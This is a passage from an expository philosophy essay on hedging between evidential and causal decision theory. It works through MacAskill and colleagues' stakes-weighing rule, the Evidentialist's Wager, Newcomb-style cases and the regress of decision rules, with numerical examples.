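The other argument concerns a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. An agent who is about to choose between boxes of medicine can read it for $5. According to EDT, the best option is to take one box without buying the book, and according to CDT it is to take both without buying it. So neither theory recommends buying the book, but with lives at stake it seems reckless not to. MacAskill and colleagues admit that these two arguments show only that uncertainty about decision theories should sometimes affect what one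 does, not that one should weigh the theories by their stakes.

### What the stakes do to our verdicts

MacAskill uses his proposal to defend CDT, even though the proposal recommends one-boxing in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. If people hedge, their verdicts about a case reflect the stakes as well as their confidence in each theory. The middle column below gives his rough estimates of the stakes under EDT relative to those under CDT, and the last column follows by arithmetic.

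| Problem | Stakes, EDT to CDT | Credence in EDT above which M favours its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, usual prizes | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| Psychopath Button | More than 99 to 1 | Less than 1% |
| Smoking lesion | About 10 to 1 | About 9% |
| Newcomb's problem with $20 and $10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Someone with a 5% credence in EDT would take one box, leave the button alone, smoke, and take both boxes when the prizes are $20 and $10. Many people give close to these answers. MacAskill used to be a convinced one-boxer, but he has almost no inclination to take one box in the $20 version. He starts to feel inclined to only when the prize in the opaque box is about twenty times the sum in the transparent one, which would correspond to a credence in EDT of about 5%. He concludes that the intuition in favour of one-boxing supports at most a small credence in EDT.

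The fit depends on the stakes and probabilities assumed in each case. MacAskill gets the 10 to 1 figure by supposing that a smoker would accept up to about a 10% chance of moving into the high-risk group for lung cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If deciding to smoke would raise the smoker's credence in the lesion by 50 percentage points, refraining is $489,000 better according to EDT, and the credence in EDT above which the weighing rule favours refraining falls to about 0.2%. Under that rule, someone with a 5% credence in EDT should give up a harmless cigarette. The rule therefore doesn't always preserve the verdict that led many philosophers to reject EDT.

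MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. We would expect this if people hedge between theories, but also if they have a little credence that their choice affects the box, as Ninan thinks they should.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

When the prizes are closer in value, a small credence in EDT may not be enough. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who wants to save as many lives as possible. One box contains one dose of a cure, and the other contains ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected her to take only that box. In lives saved,

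V(one box) = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

V(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

So one-boxing is 8.8 lives better according to EDT and one life worse according to CDT. If her credence is 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT, M favours two-boxing, since 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1.

But other people may face similar problems elsewhere, or in the distant future. If they think somewhat as she does, her choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose there are N of them, and that she would be more confident by c that each of them takes one box if she took one box herself. According to EDT, her choice is also good or bad news about all their patients, so the stakes rise to 8.8 × (1 + cN). According to CDT, the stakes are still one life, because she has no effect on what the others do. She should then take one box when

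e × 8.8 × (1 + cN) > 1 − e

If e and c are both 1%, N must be more than 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, so it would be enough if about one in ten trillion of those people faced such a problem. They conclude that an altruistic agent should generally follow EDT even if she is much more confident in CDT.

The wager matters only if the agent cares about what happens to strangers in distant places and times. If she wants only money for herself, it doesn't change the thresholds already given. Many future people must also face problems on which EDT and CDT disagree, and her choice must be evidence about theirs. Horwich thought such problems were rare in ordinary life. An evidential decision theorist who relies on the tickle defence may also think that someone who already knows her own motives learns little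 about other people from her final choice.

The other people's values matter too. In Evil Twin, the boxes contain donations to a good charity, $10,000 in one and possibly $20,000 in the other. If the predictor is 99% accurate and we consider only the agent's own donations, one-boxing is $9,600 better according to EDT. But she has a twin who always chooses as she does, plays for half as much, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. His expected gain from one-boxing cancels half of hers, which reduces EDT's figure to $4,800, while two-boxing is still $10,000 better according to CDT.

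If there were many such twins, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think that helpful and harmful correlations are very unlikely to balance exactly, so the stakes will be high according to EDT in one direction or the other. But V depends on what the agent expects, and if she has no idea which kind of correlation is more common, the two could balance in her expectations even though they don't in fact. The wager therefore works only if she has some reason to think that people who reason as she does tend to share her values. One reason is that she is such a person herself, though that is a small sample.

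If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of her, the argument seems to become stronger, but it is harder to state. The total number of lives saved is then infinite whether everyone takes one box or two. MacAskill and colleagues still rank one-boxing higher by comparing the expected value of the two choices in larger and larger regions centred on her. If helpful correlations are more common in all sufficiently large regions, the stakes according to EDT grow without limit, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favour one-boxing. However, moving people around without making any of them better or worse off can reverse the ranking. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that other views of infinite value have serious problems too.

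### Can we compare the stakes?

The calculations assume that a dollar or a life counts equally in V and U. Multiplying every CDT value by a thousand would raise the threshold in Newcomb's problem from about 0.1% to just over 50%. MacAskill and colleagues defend a common scale by pointing out that EDT and CDT use the same utilities for outcomes and disagree only about probabilities.

This is a better answer than anyone has for many pairs of moral theories. When someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, for example, V equals U for each option. If we multiplied U by a thousand, we would have to say that the umbrella matters a thousand times more if CDT is right, which seems arbitrary.

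The common scale may still seem biased towards EDT. MacAskill and colleagues compare the problem to uncertainty between total and average utilitarianism. If we make the two views agree about a world with one person, then giving everyone in a world of n people an extra unit of welfare matters n times as much on the total view. The total view will therefore usually determine what someone unsure between them should do. They reply that their scale doesn't always favour EDT, since the stakes in Evil Twin are higher according to CDT.

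FDT is harder to place on a common scale with the other theories, though MacAskill and colleagues think their argument applies to it too. In Mechanical Blackmail, once the threat has arrived, paying is $999,000 better than refusing under CDT and EDT. Under FDT, refusing is only $1,000 better, because the comparison is between losing $1,000 and never receiving the threat. If we put these figures on one scale, the victim should pay unless her credence in FDT is above 99.9%. When both transparent boxes are full, a credence in FDT of about 0.1% is enough to favour leaving the $1,000 behind.

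Someone with a 1% credence in FDT would therefore agree with Schwarz about the blackmailer and disagree with him about the boxes. But these figures probably aren't comparable, because those for FDT are averages based on what the agent knew before she learned of the threat or saw the money, while those for CDT and EDT take account of what she knows now.

### Tiny credences and endless rules

The weighing rule implies that an agent who is 99.9999% confident of CDT should still act on EDT if enough people's choices are correlated with hers. Many people will regard that as a reason to reject the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises a similar worry about expected utility, which may give too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses. In the discussion of his LessWrong post, MacAskill answered that someone who prefers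 a bounded theory for this reason should also use a bounded rule for weighing theories. A bounded rule would prevent the most extreme cases, but it would also limit the wager, which relies on the stakes growing with the number of people.

Another response is to act on whichever theory one thinks is most likely to be right. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) calls this My Favorite Theory and argues against it. On this view, a causal decision theorist can ignore tiny credences in other theories. But she also has to ignore a 49% credence in EDT, even when a million lives are at stake according to EDT and only a stick of gum according to CDT.

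She seems to need a further rule to choose between these rules, and she may be uncertain about that one too. Andrew Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should You Look Before You Leap?* (The Philosophers' Magazine).

Even people who agree to weigh theories by their stakes can disagree about how to do it. A causal version of the weighing rule uses the agent's present credences in the theories, while an evidential version uses the credences she would have if she learned what she was going to do. In MacAskill's example, an agent has a 51% credence in EDT and a 49% credence in CDT. Taking one box saves two million lives according to either theory, while taking both saves one million according to EDT and three million according to CDT. The causal version gives two boxes a value of

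0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million lives

so it recommends one box. But suppose she regards people's actual choices as evidence about which theory is right, so that taking both boxes would raise her credence in CDT to 60%. The evidential version then gives two boxes a value of

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million lives

and recommends taking both.

MacAskill argues that the regress is often harmless, because a person can stop as soon as all the rules she takes seriously recommend the same act. But he also constructs a case in which the rules never agree. An agent has about 78% credence in a risk-neutral rule and 22% in a cautious one, with the same credences at every higher level, and the recommended act changes at each level without end. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which act is most rational for her. He adds that ordinary decision theory is no less arbitrary if it takes account of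 uncertainty about facts but ignores uncertainty about itself. Even so, MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it can be solved.

### What a causal decision theorist can refuse

A causal decision theorist can also deny that uncertainty about decision theories is like the doctor's uncertainty. The first drug kills the patient if he has the second illness, but taking both boxes doesn't destroy a million dollars if EDT is right, because the boxes contain the same money whichever theory is right. So she can say that she risks choosing irrationally but doesn't risk losing $979,000.

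A defender of hedging will answer that she is trying to do what she has most reason to do, and admits she may have a very strong reason to take one box. But then we need to know in what sense she "ought" to hedge. Philosophers who discuss moral uncertainty can say that an act is morally wrong but rational for someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this answer is harder to give here, because CDT and EDT are already theories of what is rational. If CDT is right, an agent who hedges by taking one box acts irrationally in one sense and rationally in another, and a causal decision theorist may not care about the second sense.

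An agent with no credence in any rival to CDT can accept the weighing rule and still take both boxes. If e is zero, EDT contributes nothing to M, however many people's choices are correlated with hers, so M is the same as U. Updating on evidence in the usual way can't raise her credence in EDT, because it multiplies the credence she already has, which is zero. A critic can tell her that nobody should be so certain when about a fifth of specialists favour one-boxing, but that claim about how confident she should be isn't part of CDT.

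For everyone else, the wager is an argument about what to do, and it doesn't change their credences in the theories. Someone who is 99% confident of CDT can accept every step, take one box, and remain 99% confident that taking both would have been right. The same reasoning can also favour CDT's advice. Suppose the transparent box contains $980,000 and the opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, V is $990,000 for either choice, while two-boxing is $980,000 better according to CDT. Someone who is 90% confident of EDT should then take both boxes, though she wouldn't have learned that EDT is false.
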